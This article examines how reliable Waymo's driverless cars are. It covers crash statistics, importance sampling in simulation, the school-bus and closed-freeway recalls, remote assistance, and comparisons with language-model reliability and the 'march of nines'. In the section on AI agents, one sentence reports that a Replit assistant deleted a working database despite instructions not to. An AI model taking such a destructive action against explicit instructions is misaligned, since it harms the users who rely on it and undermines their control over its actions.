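The Waymo Driver has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines data from the cameras, lidar and radar to detect objects and react quickly. The slow part is meant for unusual scenes, and is a model for images and language that Waymo trained with the help of Google's Gemini. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the fast part may detect nothing in the way, while the slow part can signal that the car should turn round. Another component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a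 path for the car.

The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it. The car's response to a burning vehicle therefore depends on learned weights, as a chatbot's answer does.

Unlike a bare language model, the Driver has a separate system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can stop the car from following it. Checking a path for collisions is much easier than finding a good path. But Waymo describes the checker as AI-based, so it is not just a list of fixed rules. It also relies on the car having an accurate picture of its surroundings, so it could approve a path that hits something the sensors or software missed. And checking against physical limits wouldn't catch a car that waits too long at a dark traffic signal.

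Waymo's Simulator creates traffic for training and tests. The simplest simulations replay a recording, so the other cars behave the same way whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes suddenly, the recorded car behind may drive straight through it. In Waymo's simulations, the other road users react to the tested car, so engineers can test how a conflict would develop.

The Critic looks for poor driving on real roads and in tens of billions of simulated miles. When it finds an example, Waymo generates a better response, uses it to retrain the Driver, and tests the result in the Simulator. The new version must still pass the safety review before it goes on the road.

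Waymo writes that without a good Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains even with a good Critic, because the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all come from the same original model. If that model has learned nothing about some kind of road hazard, the Driver may mishandle it, the Simulator may never produce it, and the Critic may not detect the mistake. Waymo also uses complaints from passengers and residents, which are valuable because they don't come from the model.

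### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

The most direct test of a driverless car is to drive it and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how long this would take. They started from the rate for human drivers in the United States, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

The rule of three applies here too, with miles in place of test questions. The human rate is 0.0000000109 deaths per mile, so to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive

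3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate itself to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and it would take longer if the cars were safer.

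Less serious events can be tested much sooner. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car matches that rate. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because the rare situations that kill people may differ from the common ones that cause minor injuries.

The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that every mile is equally informative. Miles on quiet streets provide little evidence about driving on motorways. Driving behaviour can also change between software releases, so miles driven with an old release count fully only if the new one behaves the same way. Waymo uses data from earlier releases only where it considers the data still relevant.

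Waymo's cars have now driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel, a distance they could only cover by carrying passengers on public roads. A company can therefore use mileage on this scale to confirm that a car is safe after its release, but not to decide whether to release it.

### Making rare events common

In a simulator, engineers can make rare events happen as often as they like. This raises the simulated crash rate, but a method called importance sampling can correct for it.

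Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the driverless car crashes in one of every 100 such cases. Its crash rate is then one in a million trips. Engineers trying to estimate this rate by simulating ordinary traffic would need 50 million trips to see about 50 crashes.

Instead, they make a car cut in on half of all simulated trips. In 10,000 trips there are now 5,000 dangerous cut-ins and about 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight that reflects how much more often the event happens in the simulator than on the road:

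weight = real frequency/simulated frequency = 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002

The estimated crash rate is the total weight of the crashes divided by the number of trips:

50 × 0.0002/10,000 = 0.000001

This gives the correct rate of one in a million from 10,000 trips instead of 50 million. Jia and Liang's search for the most damaging sentence found failures in language models but couldn't show how often they would occur. Importance sampling can find failures and estimate how often they would occur, because it keeps track of how unlikely each test was.

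Deciding which events to make more common is the hard part with real traffic, because a crash may depend on what several vehicles do over many seconds. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding cars to drive normally most of the time and to choose when one of them should make a dangerous move. Almost every moment of driving is harmless and gives the program no information about crashes, so they trained it only on the critical moments, which in one task meant discarding 99.3% of the data.

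In their basic experiment, a simulated driverless car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million drives in ordinary traffic, but 3.2 times in 1,000 drives among the trained cars, which is about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Here is how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

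| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with trained traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout in Germany, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 |

In the last two rows, a real car drove on a track and reacted to virtual traffic, without risking a collision. The ordinary-traffic figures for the tracks are estimates rather than measurements from 25 million laps.

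On the two-lane highway, crashes became 20,000 times as common, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of about 2,100 because the crashes have unequal weights. A few likely crashes count for a lot and many far-fetched ones count for very little, so 100 crashes in the simulator provide less information than 100 crashes in ordinary traffic.

### What if the simulator is wrong?

The weights are only as accurate as the estimates of real-world frequencies used to calculate them. If dangerous cut-ins happen on one trip in 1,000, the crash rate in the small example is one in 100,000, ten times the estimate. Running more simulated trips would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The result also depends on the simulated car reacting as the real one would. If the simulated car crashes in one cut-in out of 200 and the real car crashes in one out of 100, the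 estimate will be half of what it should be.

Feng and colleagues based their simulated ordinary traffic on records of real driving. Their two methods agree, which shows that the shortcut gives the same answer as the long simulation, but not that the long simulation matches real driving.

Weighting can't account for an event that the simulator leaves out. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road. They say their method could be extended to weather and other conditions, given enough data. As it stands, the simulation could run for billions of miles without a power cut, so its estimated crash rate wouldn't reflect the risk from dark traffic signals. Importance sampling reduces the testing needed for known rare events, but people still have to discover the unknown ones on the road or think of them in advance.

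### Can engineers repair one case at a time?

Developers usually respond to a newly discovered edge case by collecting examples of it and retraining the car. Koopman argues that this can't solve the whole problem, because there are too many kinds of rare event.

In the earlier example with 10,000 kinds of odd event, about one trip in 100 included one of them. If engineers fix how the car handles 1,000 kinds, which is a huge amount of work, about one trip in 111 still includes a kind they haven't fixed. If there were just ten kinds, each happening once in 1,000 trips, fixing five would halve the share of trips affected.

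This arithmetic assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of event. A model that learns something general, such as keeping away from fires, could improve on many kinds at once, which is partly why Waymo includes a language model in its cars. Koopman expects artificial training data to help with some new combinations of familiar things, but probably not enough. Retraining can also fail to fix the case it was meant for. Koopman suspects this is especially a problem for systems that learn the whole task of driving at once, because it is hard to tell which new examples will correct an unwanted behavior.

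Koopman wants companies to catch enough edge cases that the remaining risk is acceptable, not all of them. Koopman thinks that point is "easily a decade away", if companies ever reach it. Until then, they depend on remote assistants for the common sense that the cars lack.

Waymo describes its assistants' role more modestly. In a letter quoted in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, the company calls them "a helpful safety redundancy" and says a car may ask for context even when it could confidently proceed. The power cut partly supports both views. Many of the requests were probably unnecessary, since Waymo responded by making its cars ask less often, but a car that waits at a junction until a person answers is relying on that answer.

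Koopman writes that four things have to go right for remote assistance to be safe. One is that the car has to detect when it needs help and request it, since the assistant can't help otherwise. This is difficult because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

The assistant then has to understand the situation, and a live picture may not be enough. It might show a person lying on the road but not whether the car hit them or they tripped. It also wouldn't show a "road closed" sign that the car may have passed a quarter of a mile earlier.

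The remote assistant also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer, while traffic keeps moving. Company policy may forbid the assistant from moving the car.

Assistants can also make mistakes. If a car can't tell whether a light is red and the assistant wrongly answers that it is green, the car can't catch the error before it enters the junction. Koopman therefore wants companies to train, test and monitor their assistants, and to have enough of them to handle a sudden surge in requests.

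These conditions can conflict. In San Francisco, the cars did send requests for help, but the assistants didn't have time to answer them all. Reducing the number of requests shortens the queue, but it also makes a car that has misjudged a junction more likely to drive on without anyone checking.

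## How well do driverless cars handle unusual situations on real roads?

The San Francisco power cut caused long delays, which crash statistics don't include. By those statistics, Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers. But they have also driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, in some cases after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it.

### The crash record

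By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark, which here means an estimate of how often average drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
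|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Someone suffered a serious injury or died | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Someone reported an injury of any kind | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

These figures include crashes that another driver caused.

The 95% reduction is based on few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%, which is still a very large improvement. The evidence for single cities is weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two such crashes over the same distance, and about 15% of the time they would have none.

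The improvement also varies with the type of crash. These are the numbers of crashes with any reported injury:

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Human drivers (estimate) | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One vehicle only | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| One vehicle ran into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

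Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The totals don't separate crashes where another driver hit a Waymo car from those where the Waymo car hit someone else.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

The estimate for human drivers starts from police crash records and state mileage figures for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo's cars use. Waymo counts the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. Counting vehicles makes the comparison fair because Waymo's own figure is a rate per car. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

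Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. In an invented example, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. If Waymo's cars do 80% of their driving in the centre and the rest in the suburbs, they should be compared with a human rate of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 crashes per million miles, rather than with the average for the whole city.

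The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for crashes causing any injury. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in these crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons may understate its advantage.

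The two groups still differ in other ways. Crashes are more common late at night, but the mileage data can't be used to adjust for the time of day. Waymo's cars carry no driver and sometimes no passengers, so there are fewer people inside who could be injured. That can't explain the drop in crashes that set off airbags, though, because the airbags in Waymo's cars open whether or not anyone is inside.

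The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so beating it doesn't prove that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful driver in a new car. A Swiss Re study of insurance claims partly addresses this. Across 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Swiss Re, an insurer, worked with Waymo on the study, so it isn't fully independent.

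Waymo's researchers have published their method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's current total. Waymo also releases its mileage and the official report number of each crash, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

The whole comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo considers its mileage too small.

### Too few miles to compare deaths

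Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and doesn't yet compare deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful result. Kalra and Paddock estimate that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show convincingly that their death rate is no higher than the national rate for human drivers. Waymo is only now reaching that distance, and the death rate on city streets may differ from the national rate.

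Waymo produced some indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The perfect result is not very surprising, since a car that keeps to the speed limit and has no drunk driver wouldn't start many of these conflicts. Because the crashes all came from human driving, the study doesn't cover deaths that only a driverless car would cause.

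### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a small stop sign on the side of the bus, is out. In autumn 2025, school officials in two cities reported that Waymo's cars were passing such buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

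In its recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the problem to a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software already had features to stop the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo fixed this by making the software prioritize waiting for the bus over getting out of the way.

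Waymo installed the fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 cars, on 10 December. The recall was a formal report of a safety defect, and the cars didn't have to go to a workshop. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions. When it announced the recall, it also said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

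The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when buses usually pick up and drop off students. Its lawyer wrote that five of the 19 violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo gave assurances about its software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars involved may not have had the software update yet. But The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that Austin officials had also pointed to at least three incidents after Waymo finished installing it.

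On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that its cars have had no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) on the website Bot Mutiny.

Neither statement shows how well the fix worked. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before the fix was complete, while the period after the fix lasted nearly a year and the fleet was growing. If there were 30 incidents in the two months before and 40 in the ten school months after, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly number fell from 15 to 4. NHTSA's notice mentions "a large number" of incidents but gives no count, so nobody can calculate the real monthly rates. Waymo's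 reply doesn't settle the question either, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. Even a much lower rate would mean that the cars were still making a mistake the recall was supposed to end.

### Are emergency scenes edge cases?

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "disturbing trend". In the letter, NHTSA (2026) describes cars that drove straight into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison calls this a functional insufficiency, the engineers' term for a shortcoming in a system when nothing in it has broken. He adds that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

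The letter names no company and gives no numbers, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* describes Waymo as the obvious target. Waymo declined to comment. NHTSA hadn't opened a formal investigation into the problem at that point, and Axios found it unclear how the agency would punish a company for something that can send a human driver to jail. NHTSA's press release about the letter, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, mentions that the agency has begun work on performance standards for driverless cars. Without such a standard, "safely interact with first responders" has no agreed meaning that a test could check.

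Whether Morrison is right about edge cases depends on what the term means. A situation that is rare for one driver, such as a fire engine parked across the road, can be common for a fleet. If a car comes across an emergency scene once every 10,000 miles on average, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year will see about one a year, but a fleet that drives 3 million miles a week will see about 300 a week. Waymo makes much the same point in its own defence, writing that at its scale many challenging situations "happen regularly".

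Under Koopman's definition, an emergency scene could still be an edge case if the training data contained too few like it. No two scenes have the same arrangement of vehicles, hoses, cones and people, so even thousands of examples might include nothing close to the next one. Morrison's letter doesn't contradict this, because it is about responsibility. A company can hardly excuse a failure as a freak event if it could have predicted that its cars would meet such scenes every day.

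### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

Waymo opened its freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Over the following year, its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
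| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on all its driverless cars |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing down the traffic |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

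The first three rows come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars. Waymo gives two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo stopped or restricted freeway driving after both the April and May incidents and began to resume it on 25 June.

California's motor vehicle department called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" in November, citing their repeated entry into construction zones and an attempt to pass the police in which a car briefly drove onto the shoulder (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction zone incident had caused no collisions or injuries. The company took its cars off freeways in other states too, except for tests with a trained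 person in the car. To return to California's freeways, it will have to prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns the closed lanes, and the other concerns intersections where someone directs traffic by hand, because Waymo's cars did not always stay stopped for police hand signals. Each recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which draws on the recall documents. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway* notes that one report gave 3,871, but that figure is from the earlier freeway recall.

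Waymo had already updated the software for hand signals. At the end of November, it was still working on a lasting fix for closed lanes and was keeping the cars off freeways until it was ready. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a company statement that described both recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach."

### How can both records be true?

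The crash figures don't measure most of these failures. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the closed lanes, so those incidents add nothing to its crash rate. The closed lanes were on freeways, which the comparison leaves out. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records don't count untouched vehicles. If a stopped Waymo car delays an ambulance and the patient gets worse, the figures won't include that harm.

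Even one terrible crash would barely change the average. If a Waymo car had seriously injured a child while passing a school bus, Waymo's count of serious crashes would have risen from 3 to 4, and the reduction in such crashes would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

Waymo argues that its low crash rates show its cars can handle many of the challenging situations people meet in a lifetime of driving. This is convincing for situations that often end in a crash, such as another driver running a red light, but much less so for a stopped school bus. Most drivers who pass one illegally don't hit anyone, so a car could make this mistake every time and still have a low crash rate.

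The failures also all involve temporary instructions, such as a stop arm, a row of cones or an officer's raised hand, that override the usual rules for a stretch of road. This may explain why they coexist with such good driving, since a car can be excellent at avoiding collisions and still misread these instructions. Most human crashes that Waymo's cars avoid have other causes, probably including speed, alcohol and inattention.

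There is little evidence that any human driver would have done better with the school buses. People clearly pass them illegally too, since Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before it decided on the recall. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per bus encountered, for both people and Waymo's cars. The case that people would have done better is stronger for the closed lanes. Seven cars drove between cones into construction zones on one day in May, and it is extremely unlikely that seven unrelated drivers would all do that on the same day.

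Waymo's cars run the same software, so one fault can affect many of them on the same day. The thirteen freeway incidents in spring are therefore not thirteen independent mistakes, and may come from only two or three weaknesses. The total risk from such a fault grows with the size of the fleet. But a successful repair reaches every car within about two weeks, and there is no comparable way to correct all the human drivers in a city.

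### Is a learned driver harder to repair?

In a hand-written program, an engineer can look for the instruction that makes the car drive on too early and change it. In a learned system, the behaviour depends on a huge number of weights, and engineers usually try to correct it by adding examples and retraining. Koopman suspects that this makes single faults harder to fix, because it is difficult to tell which examples will correct them. Language models can have this problem. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on sentences where its shortcut failed, it improved on most of the sentence types they included, but when they left out passive sentences, it got none of those right.

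The order of events at Waymo seems to fit the claim, but the details support it less well. Violations followed the school bus update, and more closed-lane incidents followed the freeway update in June.

Waymo's engineers found the cause of the school bus fault within weeks and could describe it in a sentence or two. It was a conflict between two priorities, which could also happen in a hand-written program. The case does show that changing one part of the software can expose a fault in another, since the car had yielded to priority vehicles without this problem until the predictions changed. Waymo didn't specify in its recall notice whether that change involved new training data, new code or both.

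The later violations may also have a different cause. If a car passes a bus because its software never detected the stop arm, the first repair could have worked as intended and still not have prevented the violation. NHTSA says its query is partly meant to find the cause.

Failed repairs are also common in ordinary vehicles. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a similar query about Ford's Maverick pickup trucks. Five owners had complained that the rear-view camera image still froze after Ford's software update. Another query that month concerned loose hardware in the battery packs of trucks and buses, where some problems had returned after the repair. Machine learning can't cause loose hardware, so a recurring fault doesn't by itself show that learning made it hard to fix.

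It is hard to check whether a rare fault has been fixed, whatever the software. Before the update of 6 November, there had been eight closed-lane incidents in 37 days. At that rate, even cars without the update would go three days without an incident about half the time. A few days without incidents are therefore weak evidence that the update worked, and a company that wants a quick answer has to rely on simulation or staged tests. According to Wilkins, the update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", so its aim may have been more to keep cars away from closures than to improve how they respond to cones.

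The claim about learned driving is therefore a plausible conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to compare how often faults return in the learned and hand-written parts of similar systems, adjusting for miles driven and for whether the cause was the same. Waymo could provide some of this evidence by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars encounter and what caused each violation.

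Restricting where the cars drive is a more dependable fix, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. Waymo can't avoid school buses so easily, because the buses use the same streets as its passengers. The nearest equivalent would be to stop the service while children are getting on and off the buses, as the Austin school district asked.

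## What explains the difference between language models and driving?

When Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes, the company could take them off freeways. The maker of a general chatbot can't keep it away from negation or trick questions in the same way, because users decide what to type. Much of the contrast between driving and language comes from practical differences like this one:

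| Factor | Driverless cars | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on inputs | The company chooses roads, speeds and weather | Users can type anything |
| Agreed right answer | Usually | For sums and facts, less often for advice |
| Counting use and errors | Miles and crash reports | Only the company can count prompts, and many errors go unnoticed |
| Safe fallback | Stopping, which can endanger or delay others | Declining or asking, if the model detects the problem |
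| Cost of an error | Injury or death, often to strangers | Anything from a wasted minute to a serious loss, mostly for the user |
| Who can test it | Mainly the company | Anyone |
| Law (United States) | Permits, crash reports and recalls | Nothing similar for ordinary wrong answers |

A driverless car also has only one job. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that driving is "almost like a single vertical", while software engineering alone covers a wider range of tasks.

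People mostly agree on what a car should have done, though nobody has defined good behaviour around firefighters precisely enough to test it. It is harder to agree on what a language model should have done, even in routine office work. For example, the τ-bench benchmark tests AI agents, which are language models that take actions such as changing a booking. Earlier researchers had found wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only the other 26.

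To calculate an error rate, you need the number of errors and the amount of use. A car's odometer records how far it has driven, and a crash leaves damage that somebody usually reports. A chatbot company can count prompts, but "thanks" and a question about a drug dose each count as one. Errors are even harder to count, because a person who believes a wrong answer has no reason to report it.

Falling back is easier for a language model than for a car, because a chatbot can pause to ask for clarification, whereas a car on a freeway has to do something immediately. But both have to detect that they need help. Rabanser and colleagues measured this in agents by pairing each task an agent completed with each one it failed, and checking how often it was more confident about the one it completed. Guessing would give 50%. By this measure, recent models have generally improved on τ-bench but not on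 GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest did worse than older ones. An agent can also act before anyone notices a problem. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the company Replit that deleted a working database despite instructions not to.

A car can injure people who never chose to ride in it, and its maker then faces claims, recalls and perhaps a ban. A chatbot's mistakes mostly affect its users, who have to check the answers or live with the results. But a tribunal in British Columbia confirmed in 2024 that companies are liable for information their chatbots give to customers. Karpathy also argues that errors in text can be serious. He says a mistake in important software could leak hundreds of millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he calls the possible harm "almost unbounded".

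US regulators can act on a pattern of driving errors even when nobody has been hurt, as California did when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. No federal agency counts a chatbot's wrong answers or orders a recall because of them. A company that uses a language model in a regulated product, such as a medical device, may still have to meet that product's rules.

### How reliable are human drivers?

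The best-known argument about the contrast between the two fields is in *Humans are very reliable agents* (Vance, 2022). Vance asked why AI had advanced so fast in language and images while self-driving cars seemed stuck in testing. Vance proposed that benchmarks measure average performance, but a driverless car has to match people's worst-case performance, which is extremely good.

Vance's example of a benchmark was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which the top models get about 99.9% right. The test has only 10,000 images, a handful of them ambiguous, so it can't measure much higher reliability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reached about 99.997% with a text generator that it built to be unusually reliable. For drivers, Vance assumed one death per 100 million miles and 100 decisions per mile:

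1/(100,000,000 × 100) = one fatal decision in 10 billion

That is a reliability of 99.99999999%, or ten nines. (The percentage in Vance's post has an eleventh nine by mistake.)

Newer figures hardly change the result. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.34 in 2022. At 100 decisions per mile, this is one death in 9.1 billion decisions, compared with one in 7.5 billion in 2022. The rate for the first three months of 2026 was 0.99, or one death in 10.1 billion decisions.

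The number of decisions per mile is a guess, and changing it to 10 or 1,000 would remove or add a nine. The choice of what to count as a failure matters much more:

| What counts as a failure | Miles per failure | Decisions per failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| A death (2025) | 91 million | 9.1 billion |
| A reported injury (2013) | 1.3 million | 130 million |
| A vehicle in a crash (2022) | 300,000 | 30 million |
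| A slip, such as drifting in the lane (invented) | 10 | 1,000 |

The same drivers have ten nines of reliability if only deaths count, but three if every slip counts. Benchmark scores are closer to the last row, because they count every wrong answer, including ones a user would notice at once. Comparing a model's errors per question with drivers' deaths per mile therefore counts all of the model's mistakes but only the drivers' fatal ones.

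The two rates also cover different kinds of input. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% error rate on Humanity's First Exam was measured on questions chosen because some model had failed them, while the death rate covers every mile people drive, most of them uneventful.

"Worst-case" is also a misleading name for what Vance calculated, because deaths per mile is an average too. Millions of uneventful miles dilute the dangerous ones, just as ordinary questions dilute edge cases in a benchmark. Driving differs because its average rate of very severe failures has to be extremely low.

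### Correctable mistakes and safer roads

Several readers replied to Vance that a driver makes few life-or-death decisions, because the driver can correct most mistakes with another decision. One had read that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to fix it. Another pointed out that people avoid disasters by being cautious, for example by slowing down when they see something they don't understand.

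That reader thought existing models could reach six or seven nines on MNIST by answering "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2% of digits. Another reader asked how, and the suggestion was to accept an answer only when the model is at least 90% confident. This might work for digits, but MNIST is too small to prove it. If a model declined 20 of the 10,000 images and got the rest right, the rule of three implies that its failure rate could still be 0.03%, which would mean fewer than four nines of reliability.

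Other people replied that engineers deserve part of the credit for the ten nines, because they design roads and vehicles that make crashes less likely and less deadly. One reader wrote that in tests, drivers steered more precisely with joysticks than with steering wheels but crashed more, because joysticks made it easier to give an extreme input by accident. Jobs also have safeguards that developed around the mistakes people make, and these may not catch a machine's mistakes if they are different.

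Readers also disagreed about whether to compare self-driving cars with a sober, alert driver or with the average driver. The average driver would be the right comparison if self-driving cars replaced every driver. But a driverless taxi mostly replaces a taxi driver, who is probably sober, although cheap rides could also keep some drunk people from driving.

Vance wrote that Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, still hadn't reached large scale after thirteen years. Since then, Waymo's cars have had a much better crash record than human drivers. So machines could match human reliability, at least on city streets that the company chose. Vance had expected them to do so eventually.

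This record doesn't show that Waymo's learned models have ten nines on their own, because the cars also rely on detailed maps, a separate system that checks each path, and remote staff. The cars also haven't driven far enough for a useful comparison of deaths, which are the failures Vance counted. Vance's explanation has held up better than the examples. Cars took longer to reach the public because they had to meet a much stricter standard, and they met it with a system of protections as well as a better model.

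### Does each nine take the same effort?

Vance wrote that each extra nine typically takes another unit of engineering effort. Karpathy made the same claim in the interview with Patel, calling it a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine. Going from 90% to 99% then takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. If a nine costs c units of effort, then after E units

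failure rate = 10^(−E/c)

Steady work cuts the failure rate by the same factor each year, but the product may need several more years after the demonstration looks finished. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself in 1986, and Andrej Karpathy had what seemed a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014. He thinks his team at Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in five years, where each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate.

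METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that the time Tesla's self-driving software could drive between failures was doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, a nine, which is a tenfold improvement or 3.3 doublings, would take about five and a half years. That is slower than Karpathy remembers, but he wasn't sure of the number, and the two estimates may cover different years and kinds of failure.

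Karpathy expected language agents to follow a similar path wherever mistakes have serious consequences. He thought artificial general intelligence was still about a decade away and that agents were far from reliable (Roytburg, 2025, *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*).

Patel objected to the comparison because much of the work on self-driving went into recognising objects and giving the car some common sense, which language models now provide from the start. Taking AI into a new field might then be more like launching an existing self-driving car in a new city. Karpathy replied that the models still have many gaps. Patel added that a car has to react within a fraction of a second, which limits the size of its model. He also said that another copy of a chatbot costs very little, while another driverless taxi needs a whole car. Karpathy mostly agreed with both points. These differences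 explain why language products can spread faster, but they don't affect how much work each extra nine of reliability takes.

### Have agents gained nines since then?

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in February, he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He had been too pessimistic about when agents would become useful, but this is little evidence about the later nines of reliability. A programmer who reviews the code can benefit from an agent that fails one time in ten, whereas a passenger can't accept that failure rate from a car.

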